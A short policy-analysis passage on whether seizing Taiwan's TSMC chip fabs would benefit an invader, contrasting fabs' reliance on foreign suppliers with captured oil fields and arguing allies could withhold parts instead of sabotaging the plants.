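A fab depends on its suppliers far more than an oil field does. A Soviet army could have used captured petrol immediately, and with some rigs it could have drilled new wells. Pham and Scholten point out that Japan could seize Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War and use the oil. China would have a similar reason to seize TSMC's fabs if they needed nothing from abroad, but because they rely heavily on foreign suppliers, Pham and Scholten think an invasion would defeat its own purpose.

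This seems right for the most advanced chips, though perhaps not for all chips. According to Bloomberg's 2024 report, Huawei had already built a phone to rival the iPhone with chips made on older ASML machines. Chinese engineers might get some of TSMC's less advanced lines working again, or learn a lot by taking the newest machines apart. Colby's objection to leaving the plants "untouched" is therefore only partly answered.

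The fabs' dependence on suppliers does give the allies more time. The oil planners had to act before the enemy arrived, but captured fabs, unlike captured fuel, would not help an invading force win the battle for Taiwan. The allies could therefore wait until they knew the outcome, then withhold parts, materials and technical help for as long as they chose. Engineers would not have to sabotage their own workplace, and the fabs could resume production if Taiwan survived the invasion.
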